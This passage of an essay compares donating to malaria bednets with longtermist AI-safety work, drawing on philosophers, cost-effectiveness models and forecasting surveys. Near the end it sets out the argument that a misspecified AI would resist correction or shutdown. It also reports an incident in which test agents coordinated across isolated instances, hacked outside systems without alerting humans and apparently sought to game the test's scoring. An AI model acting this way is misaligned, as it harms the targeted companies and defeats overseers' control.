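 It doesn't succeed against someone who treats the long-run benefits as a bonus.

Berger mostly avoids the problem, because his comparison is narrower. He told 80,000 Hours that he favours concentrated work on specific catastrophic risks, including AI, but doubts that vaguer projects, such as improving society's judgement, do more for the future than making people healthier and richer. He knew of no good measure of society's judgement, and he wasn't convinced that better judgement would prevent wars, because a government that can predict its rivals' reactions more accurately might take more risks.

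He isn't even sure that economic growth is good for the long run. Over the next few centuries, new technology might create more dangers than it removes. Over a million years, he expects it to make humanity safer, because without it an asteroid or another natural disaster would eventually wipe us out. Since the long-run effect of growth is so uncertain that it could be good or bad, Ruth shouldn't put much weight on it, and her case for bednets is stronger if it rests on the children they save.

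### Nets or growth?

Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, Singer said that he was "not against longtermism at all", though he thought the movement had put too much emphasis on it. People who put the global poor first also disagree about how to help them. Singer wanted effective altruists to take more seriously the objection that charities like those GiveWell favours only relieve the symptoms of poverty, and to look for feasible structural changes that would make a real difference.

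Wiblin asked Berger why work on policy and science for poor countries didn't easily beat bednets. Policies that speed up economic growth are an obvious candidate. A bednet protects a few people for a few years, whereas a good reform can raise the incomes of millions and help them pay for their own healthcare.

Berger answered by multiplying estimates. Giving money to the world's poorest people does roughly 100 times as much good as giving it to people in a rich country. Open Philanthropy's experience in the United States suggested that work on policy and science might multiply the value of a donation by between 10 and 1,000, and probably closer to 10. Doing that work for the very poor could therefore do about 1,000 times as much good as giving money to people in a rich country. But Berger also thought that bednets did about ten times as much good as giving cash to the very poor, so they also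 come to about 1,000 times.

After a few years of searching, his team had found some causes that looked about as good as GiveWell's top charities, but nothing ten times better that could absorb a lot of money. He chose to fund both. About half of his programme's giving had gone to GiveWell's top charities, and $17.5 million went to Target Malaria, which hopes to use genetic engineering to crash the population of a mosquito species that spreads much of Africa's malaria.

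GiveWell has broadened its work too. In 2025, it allocated $303 million, 71 per cent of the money it directed, to programmes outside its top charities.

The argument over growth is hard to settle because the result depends so much on a campaign's chance of success, as a made-up example shows. In a country of 50 million people with an average income of $1,000, a reform that raised incomes by 1 per cent would add $500 million a year. A $10 million campaign with a 10 per cent chance of bringing the reform about two years sooner would have an expected benefit of $100 million. That is ten times its cost, which makes it about as good as bednets by Berger's estimate. If the chance were 1 per cent, the campaign would do no more good than handing out the money.

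A donor can't use a trial to find out which of those percentages is right. If she funds the campaign, she is relying on the kind of estimate that Melchin has learned to distrust, so she can't reject AI safety merely because it relies on judgement. She can still point out that poor countries have often passed reforms and grown richer, so she has some history to learn from.

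## The case for putting the far future first, and the doubts about it

If strong longtermists are right, it matters little whether Ruth buys bednets or backs economic reform, because protecting the far future would do much more good than either. Their argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

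Bostrom's 2003 argument was meant for people who want to maximise total wellbeing. Beckstead (2013) reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. In *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, tried to show that many other moral views also lead to that conclusion.

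The argument needs five premises:

1. Humanity may last for millions of years or longer, so the future may hold vastly more people than the present.
2. A period of history has the same value whenever it occurs.
3. Every further period in which people live good lives makes history better, and it adds just as much however many good periods came before.
4. Some things we can do now would change our descendants' prospects by more than a ridiculously small amount.
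5. The value of a gamble is its expected value, even when the chance of success is tiny.

Together they make small reductions in extinction risk look enormously valuable. If 100 trillion people are still to come, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

Ruth's belief about the child in 2300 commits her only to the second premise. The argument depends on that premise, because even a modest annual discount on future wellbeing would defeat it. But she can doubt any of the other premises without caring less about that child. In an outline of his thesis, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead accepts that if his ethical conditions are relaxed enough, the far future matters much less and health in poor countries becomes more pressing.

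### The numbers behind the argument

Greaves and MacAskill count everything more than about 100 years away as the far future. They compare bednets, which they assume save one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, with several ways of protecting the far future.

The result depends on how many future people they expect. Their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that 10 billion people live on Earth in each century for a million years. The middle estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that people fill the solar system. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for settling other stars and for digital minds.

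| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10¹⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the cautious estimate, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic preparedness narrowly. Only AI safety beats bednets, and its figure has the least evidence behind it. NASA spent $71 million on a survey that found over 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, so the cost of finding asteroids is fairly well known. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, well below what most surveyed experts say. They also guess that $1 billion would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would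 otherwise happen, and say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide that number.

Every option in the table beats bednets on the larger estimates of the future population. But those estimates come mostly from unlikely scenarios with enormous populations. Adding a 1 per cent chance that a trillion people live in each century for 100 million years makes the expected number of future people about 100 times as large as the cautious estimate.

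Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in their case: the cost-effectiveness numbers, cluelessness, and the reliance on expected value when probabilities are tiny. The philosopher David Thorstad, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Greaves, has focused on another assumption, that humanity will survive long enough to benefit.

### A future that stays dangerous

Many people who work on existential risk think it is high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions one estimate of 1 in 6 for this century and another of nearly 1 in 5. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, uses a simple model to show why a higher risk does not always make reducing it more valuable, though it seems natural that it would.

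Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it and nothing if humanity doesn't, and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If we survive this century, we gain v. We then have a chance of 1 − r of surviving the next century too, a chance of (1 − r)² of surviving the one after that, and so on. The total value of surviving this century is therefore

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

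Now suppose that donors cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The risk falls from r to r − fr, so the chance of survival rises by fr. Multiplying this by the value of surviving gives

gain = fr × v/r = fv

The risk, r, cancels out. When it is higher, donors have more danger to remove, but survival is also less valuable because another catastrophe will probably come soon.

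If each century is worth v and the risk is 20 per cent a century, surviving this one is worth v/0.2, or 5v. Cutting this century's risk by 1 per cent raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.802, a gain of 0.002 × 5v, or 0.01v. If the risk were 2 per cent a century, the same fractional cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.0002, but survival would be worth 50v, so the gain would still be 0.01v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v, which is a great deal but far less than the value of trillions of future lives.

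The result is much larger if the risk falls sharply after this century. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v, and the same 1 per cent cut gains 0.002 × 1,000v, or 2v, which is 200 times as much as before.

So anyone who thinks the risk is high now and that reducing it is astronomically valuable must also believe in what longtermists call a time of perils, a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Harris writes in *Summary*, a guide to Thorstad's paper, that the dangerous period would have to last fewer than 50 centuries and that the risk would then have to fall below 1 per cent a century. Those limits are generous, since at a risk of 20 per cent a century humanity would have about a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries.

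The future could become safer because richer societies may spend more on protecting themselves, and one disaster would be unlikely to kill people living on several planets. Thorstad considers three arguments for a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls, and finds none convincing.

Longtermists can reply that they don't have to be sure the risk will fall. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20 per cent, the expected gain is about 0.21v, still 21 times the gain with constant risk. The possibility of safety accounts for more than half of the expected gain unless its chance is below about 1 in 200. Thorstad might well put the chance below that. But a donor who does so needs to be confident about how people will live thousands of years from now, and critics of longtermism usually distrust that sort of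 confidence.

The model also greatly changes Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI. They assume that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of AI catastrophes, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the total risk from all causes stays at 20 per cent a century, and each century has 10 billion people, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. Spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.05 lives on average. That is twice as many as bednets save, compared with 4,000 times as many on their cautious estimate. If $1 billion prevented only 0.4 per cent of AI catastrophes, bednets would save more lives.

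Researchers at Rethink Priorities also found that the two causes can be similarly cost-effective when the far future doesn't count for much. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a model by her colleague Laura Duffy that covers only the next three generations. In this model, the Against Malaria Foundation was roughly competitive with projects that reduce existential risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. Projects that reduce it by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as the foundation. Researchers in the field typically estimate that an effective project achieves between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion, so by these estimates some projects would be less cost-effective than the foundation's bednets.

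Another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, modelled longer futures. In the model, preventing extinction is worth 110 million times more if the danger passes and the population grows very fast than if risk and population both stay constant.

A persistent risk of extinction lowers the value of all long-term work. Protection against pandemics is worth less if something else will soon wipe us out, and so is better government, because it will last only as long as humanity does. AI safety may be a partial exception, since advanced AI is one of the few things that might end the dangerous period. A donor who expects well-designed AI to protect people from later threats has a reason to rank AI safety above other long-term work, but this expectation adds another uncertain claim to the argument.

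Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three errors have made reducing existential risk look far more valuable than it is. The first is to confuse a cut in this century's risk with a cut in total risk over all time. The second is to ignore the background risk from other causes. The third is about future population, where longtermists tend to ask how many people the universe could support, even though demographers expect the world's population to level off and perhaps shrink.

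Thorstad still cares about catastrophe. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with the podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert, he praises effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID. But he thinks preventing malaria may be worth more once people correct the calculations. He also doubts that existential risk is high, so his model mainly challenges people who think it is.

### Can anyone tell what will help?

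In the talk *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves says the most serious objection is that the far future is too hard to affect. The effects of most of our actions seem to fade over time, like ripples on a pond.

She and MacAskill answer that some changes last. If humanity goes extinct, it will almost certainly stay extinct. A superintelligent AI that took control of the world might also keep control for as long as civilisation exists, because software can copy itself and doesn't grow old. A dictator who got such a system first could use it to make his ideology permanent. To do good, a donor would only have to make these outcomes a little less likely, without predicting anything else about the year 5000.

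Cluelessness is a deeper problem, because we may be unable to tell whether an act makes things better or worse. Even a trip to the shops can delay a stranger by a few seconds and change which child he later conceives. Over centuries, the effects on who exists will probably matter far more than the shopping. In a 2016 paper, Greaves argued that this shouldn't worry us when the choice is trivial. We have no more reason to expect good unpredictable effects from going than from staying at home, so they cancel out in expected value.

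Good and bad accidental effects may not cancel exactly. *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, an abstract from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, points out that harming is easier than benefiting, and concludes that accidental effects are more likely to be bad. But this applies to nearly everything people do, so it gives Ruth little help in choosing between two charities.

There are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects from work on AI safety. Research may prevent a catastrophe or, as Matthews feared in 2015, bring it closer. Thorstad tells Pierson and Gibert that lobbying about existential risk provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, and that governments therefore failed to deal with fraud and deepfake pornography. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is a reasonable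 default for research on a well-understood fault, but it is less convincing for political campaigns, where opponents can react in ways that nobody planned for.

Donors may also be missing something important. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who knew nothing of the scientific and industrial revolutions to come. These longtermists might have tried to help future people by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility when we calculate expected value, and then do the best we can with what we know, as in every other decision. By this reasoning the medieval donors were rational, but few people today would wish that their efforts had been better funded.

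Some philosophers think that when the evidence is this thin, a reasonable person should consider a range of probabilities rather than settle on one, and should call one option better only if it does more good on every probability in the range. If bednets do more good than AI safety on some of those probabilities, she can't say that AI safety is better.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would go that far. In their example, they have to make three assumptions for AI safety to save only 0.001 lives per $100: that 10¹⁴ future people are expected, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that chance. They call this combination unreasonable, though they are less certain that a reasonable person must exclude it from her range.

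Their example isn't a full answer. It assumes that humanity will last another million years. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent a century, much milder pessimism about AI safety work would be enough to put bednets ahead. The example also covers only the possibility that this work achieves little, whereas a donor who takes the backlash seriously will include some probabilities on which it does harm.

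Cluelessness affects all long-term work, but some of it much more than the rest. It is hard to see, for example, how looking for asteroids could make a collision more likely. Clatterbuck says she can roughly guess what will happen if she gives a hospital protective equipment, but has no idea what will happen if she changes how American democracy works. AI policy looks more like changing democracy, while testing an AI system for a known fault looks more like equipping the hospital.

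This problem applies to bednets too, as Berger's example of the saved neighbour showed. If long-run effects outweigh everything else and we can't estimate them, Ruth can't claim that bednets are the best choice overall. But she can say that if those effects give her no reason to prefer either charity, she still has her original reason for choosing bednets, which is that children will die of malaria without them.

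Investing the money until people know more is at least possible. Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. So funds can last for centuries, but their trustees may never know how to help people a million years later.

### Long odds

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, if Ruth gave her $5,500 to AI safety, it would have about a 1-in-18-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

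At such odds, maximising expected value can lead to choices that look wrong. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours the gamble when the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning.

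It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something just as strange. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a guaranteed benefit and moves through a series of gambles, each very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a much bigger prize. Each step seems sensible, yet the last gamble is a tiny chance of something enormous. If you prefer the guaranteed benefit to that gamble, and your preferences are consistent, you must refuse at least one step, which means turning down a slightly smaller chance of winning no matter how much bigger the prize gets.

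Beckstead had already called this a paradox in his thesis, and candidly said he had no solution. He recommended that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", because we know of no consistent set that does better. That advice would also allow Ruth to buy bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the odds aren't tiny for society as a whole. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, when the risk of dying is about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill concede that this comparison doesn't work well for individual donors, since it is hard to find everyday decisions that depend on probabilities as small as Ruth's. They suspect that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable.

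A government might therefore have good reason to fund AI safety even if Ruth may reasonably decline to. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because a billion-dollar budget could be made up of many donations the size of hers. If the whole budget is worth funding, a donor who declines needs to explain why her share isn't.

One explanation is that she cares about making a difference herself. Effective altruists are themselves divided about being risk-neutral, and Clatterbuck describes three kinds of risk aversion that Rethink Priorities built into its models:

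- **Avoiding the worst.** Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will usually care even more about existential risk than expected value recommends.
- **Making a difference.** Someone who hates the thought of wasting money, or making things worse, will tend to favour global health.
- **Avoiding unknown odds.** Someone who dislikes betting when she doesn't know the probabilities will also tend to favour global health.

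The chance of doing harm matters a lot in these models. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20 per cent chance of affecting existential risk, and any effect has a 55 per cent chance of being good. The project therefore has an 80 per cent chance of doing nothing, an 11 per cent chance of helping and a 9 per cent chance of doing harm. A donor who cares only about expected value may still fund it if the good effects are large enough. But for people averse to making no difference or to unknown odds, the more speculative projects in the models quickly became worse than doing nothing.

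Longtermists object that an altruist should care about how the world turns out, whoever deserves the credit. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that nobody knows humanity's odds of surviving the century, and that funding pandemic preparedness doesn't obviously make those odds any more uncertain. Clatterbuck now finds difference-making less persuasive as a basis for decisions, but she became more averse to unknown odds during the project, as she saw how much the value of existential risk work depended on numbers she had no information about.

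These doubts apply to extinction risk work in general, and most strongly to projects that do good only if they prevent a catastrophe. They apply less to air filters and protective equipment, which reduce ordinary illness even if no deadly pandemic comes. Clatterbuck guesses that AI governance and testing are fairly safe choices for a risk-averse donor, and that pausing AI development is riskier because less scrupulous developers might get ahead. She stresses that this is speculation.

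Her clearest result was that campaigns to free hens from cages looked good under every approach the team tried, because they help huge numbers of animals and are likely to work.

### Is it bad if future people never exist?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would prevent all future people from existing.

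Ruth could side with most people here. On a person-affecting view, people who are never born are not victims, since they don't exist to be worse off. Extinction would be terrible for those it killed, but losing the trillions who might have followed would not make it worse. Someone who holds this view can care just as much as a longtermist about a child who will be born in 2300.

Beckstead argues at length that such views face extreme difficulties. In a separate discussion, he also gives a reply that avoids the question of whether creating people is good. It starts from ordinary conservation. When we decide whether to leave enough resources for later generations, it clearly matters that their lives go well, and it seems to matter more if there will be more of them. By analogy, if humanity survives for a long time, it is very important that its future is good.

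Greaves and MacAskill use the same idea to argue that this objection is weaker against AI safety than against other long-term work. An asteroid that wiped us out would leave nobody behind, but if a superintelligent AI or a dictator took over, there might still be an enormous population whose lives work on AI could improve. They give the same reply to the gloomier objection that most future lives may be bad. If the future is likely to be miserable, preventing extinction could do harm, but making the future less miserable would still be good.

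The reply depends on who would live in that future. A dictator might rule billions of humans. After an AI takeover, the population might be almost entirely AIs, and their lives would matter only if they could have experiences. If an AI killed everyone and left nothing conscious behind, on a person-affecting view this would be no worse than an asteroid killing everyone.

Our choices about AI would also affect who is born, so the people in the better future might not be the people who would have lived in the worse one. In that case, nobody would be better off, and a strict person-affecting view gives no way to tell which future is better. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes the strict view implausible. Climate policy also changes who is born, and few people believe that this removes our reasons to protect future generations from climate change.

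In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen considers a common intuition that lies between these views. On this view, adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, but adding a miserable one makes it worse. He says longtermists can still argue from this that the long-run future is overwhelmingly important, given some further assumptions. For example, they could argue that the future might contain vast numbers of miserable people and that we could do something to prevent this.

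Clatterbuck draws a similar lesson from her work on risk. She says some futures in which humanity survives for a very long time may be worse than extinction, such as those with even more factory farming, huge numbers of mistreated digital minds, or an AI dictatorship that makes people wretched. A donor who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome should perhaps focus less on preventing extinction and more on making such futures less likely.

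Doubts about population ethics therefore lower the value of preventing extinction more than the value of AI safety. If these doubts are Ruth's only objection, they give her more reason to move money from asteroid defense to AI safety than from AI safety to bednets.

### Does Ruth have to do what is best?

Even if protecting the far future would do the most good, Ruth may not be obliged to do it. She may think no number of small benefits to distant strangers can outweigh one child's claim to be saved from malaria.

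Greaves and MacAskill reply that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it. They point out that a citizen deciding whether to vote or fight in the Second World War might do very little for any particular person, but may still be obliged to act. A footnote concedes that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. But bednets don't save identified people either, so Ruth can't use the objection as easily as a doctor with a patient in front of him.

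*In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies instead that a good person wants to act well, not just do her duty. If she has decisive reasons to do the most good, it matters little whether anyone calls doing so an obligation.

Some critics fear that strong longtermism would justify atrocities, since almost any crime looks small beside trillions of lives. Greaves and MacAskill think serious moral rules still apply, and that there is nearly always a decent way to achieve the same long-term good. In the comments on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, Yudkowsky argues more practically that people who commit atrocities for a brighter future almost never bring it about, whether they promise it in two years or in a million.

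### Weaker forms of longtermism

People who reject strong longtermism needn't ignore the far future. They can still accept the milder definition of longtermism used in *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

*Towards a Weaker Longtermism* proposes giving the near and far future roughly equal weight. The post admits that the exact balance is arbitrary, but argues that almost any serious weight on the far future would mean spending much more than we do now on preventing existential catastrophes. Roughly equal weighting would also let people ask whether a particular reduction in risk justifies the sacrifices it requires of those alive today, whereas if the far future outweighs everything, nearly any reduction justifies nearly any sacrifice.

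Yudkowsky doubts that impartial reasoning can produce equal weights for present and future people. If future people are counted by number at all, he says, they will vastly outweigh people alive today. He thinks people who favour a fifty-fifty split care about several things and don't want to give any of them up. He doesn't object to that, and suggests they say so instead of looking for a calculation that supports the split.

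A donor who values both near-term and long-term good may also do better by funding one charity that provides both than by splitting her money between two. Suppose $100 buys 10 units of long-term good from one charity, 10 units of near-term good from another, or 7 units of each from a third. If Ruth splits her $100 between the first two, she gets 5 units of each. If she gives equal weight to both kinds of good, she should give it all to the third. Air filters might do both, since they help people now and could also protect them in a deadly pandemic. Such a donor should therefore look for projects like this before dividing her money between bednets and AI safety.

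Leading longtermists also ask for less in practice than the strong version of their theory might suggest. One commenter on the post notes that Ord, who believes existential risk is a key global priority, has suggested spending about 0.1 per cent of GDP on reducing it, which would be roughly $100 billion a year for the whole world. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote their paper, the only major foundation that focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They claim only that, at today's level of spending, more money should go to the far future. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already devoted 10 per cent of its output to the best long-term work.

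## Doubts about AI risk itself

Even if Ruth came to accept that the far future matters a great deal, she could still give every dollar she donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. She may think that powerful AI is decades away, or that it would never do permanent damage. She may expect companies and governments to deal with the danger without her, or doubt that her donation would make any difference. She may also distrust the people warning about AI, since many of them entered the field because they were already worried about it.

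### Two groups that barely moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) examines why people disagree about AI risk. In the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists.

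The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', and many of the participants who had changed their estimates said the arguments weren't the reason.

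Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The worried group began its own summary with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, though, and one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' version left this out.

The groups also agreed about something that outsiders might expect to divide them. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next:

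- how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Asked when AI would replace people as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

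The two groups' forecasts are much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. So a donor who cares equally about people in every century can't take much comfort from the sceptics' view, although she could reasonably think that her money will do little about a disaster in 2700.

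The sceptics' forecast for this century doesn't undermine the longtermist calculation either. Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, slightly below the sceptics' median. Someone who agrees with the sceptics and still opposes funding AI safety needs a further reason, such as Thorstad's point about continuing risk or a doubt about what the money achieves.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. They expected the answer to even one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics put little weight on long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The worried group's views depended more on whether alignment research succeeds, so the same news could change one group's views without changing the other's.

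### Powerful AI may be far off

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers a letter in which the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the whole idea of superintelligence. Pinker thinks people who fear it treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

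Alexander replies that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass humans. He adds that Pinker has seemed to doubt further progress at every stage since 2019.

This reply doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. A system that needs laboratory trials to learn how a disease spreads can't become all-knowing overnight. But a system doesn't have to know everything to be dangerous, and the people trying to control it also have to learn by experiment.

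Measurements of AI systems' abilities don't suggest that progress is stalling. METR, a nonprofit that tests these abilities, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record on 20 April 2026 as 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

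The institute was surveying its panel of AI experts at the time, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. They didn't expect a model to reach eight hours until 2030. If the Mythos figure doubled only once a year, a model would reach eight hours before the end of 2027.

These are software tasks, and success at them doesn't show that a model could run a hospital. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much more demanding. A commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance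 by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

The date of 2050 is often quoted without its condition, which is that the panel agrees at some point this century. Once the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't is included, the forecasts imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. But a one-in-five chance within 13 years is high enough to plan for. AI could also become dangerous at hacking or weapons design long before it outperforms accountants.

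Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Since then the panel has moved a little towards the leaders' views. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

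Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions that superforecasters and specialists made in 2022. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to get cheaper much faster than it did, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general.

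This evidence badly weakens the claim that powerful AI is too distant to worry about, but it doesn't show whether such AI would be dangerous.

Even if AGI is 50 years away, the delay alone is a poor reason for a longtermist to ignore it, because extinction in 2076 would prevent nearly as many future lives as extinction in 2036. A better argument for waiting is that early work may be useless. Karnofsky once compared such work to designing Facebook before the Internet, and a donor who agreed could invest her money until the technology was clearer. Waiting made more sense in 2012 than it does today, because researchers can now study the systems they are worried about.

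### AI may do harm without ending civilisation

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity is "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote her and also set out the argument she rejects:

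1. People can't specify exactly what they want, so an AI may pursue a goal that differs from what they meant. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, gains resources and stops people from changing the goal.
3. An AI that can improve itself may become far more capable than people in a short time.
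4. When people notice the problem and try to correct the AI or switch it off, it resists.
5. If it is capable enough, people lose.

Swoboda and colleagues also describe a disaster that doesn't require a rogue AI, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Mitchell's reply doesn't apply to this scenario, because a terrorist's AI could do what the terrorist wanted.

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of its agents. They worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any humans, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the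 attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

This is good evidence for the start of the argument. OpenAI wanted to measure its agents' abilities, and the agents broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a different goal. This happened without anyone having to make them hate people or want power. The sceptics in the 2023 study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, so they should now be somewhat more worried.

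But the attack doesn't show that an AI could improve itself until people could no longer control it, or defeat a determined effort to shut it down. People found out about the attack and investigated. Killing eight billion people, many of whom live far from any computer, would also be far harder than breaking into a company. So the attack makes it much harder to believe that AI systems will reliably stay within the limits their developers set, but it leaves open whether going beyond those limits could cause an existential catastrophe.

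In surveys, experts' risk estimates fall quickly as the harm gets larger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about harm over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its panel's views between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel's overall figures for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

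| Harm from AI | Who answered | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | The institute's expert panel | 62% |
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from AI's dangerous capabilities, by late 2030 | Saeri and colleagues' experts | 21.5% |
| Deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, by 2050 | The institute's expert panel | 2% |
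| The same, by 2100 | The institute's expert panel | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | Sceptics in the 2023 study | 0.12% |
| The same | Worried group in the 2023 study | 20% |

These groups answered different questions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 21.5 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because its threshold is a million deaths and it also includes purely financial losses. The panel's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher. Even a disaster on that scale might not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. But the panel's 5 per cent wouldn't include an AI that took permanent control without killing anyone.

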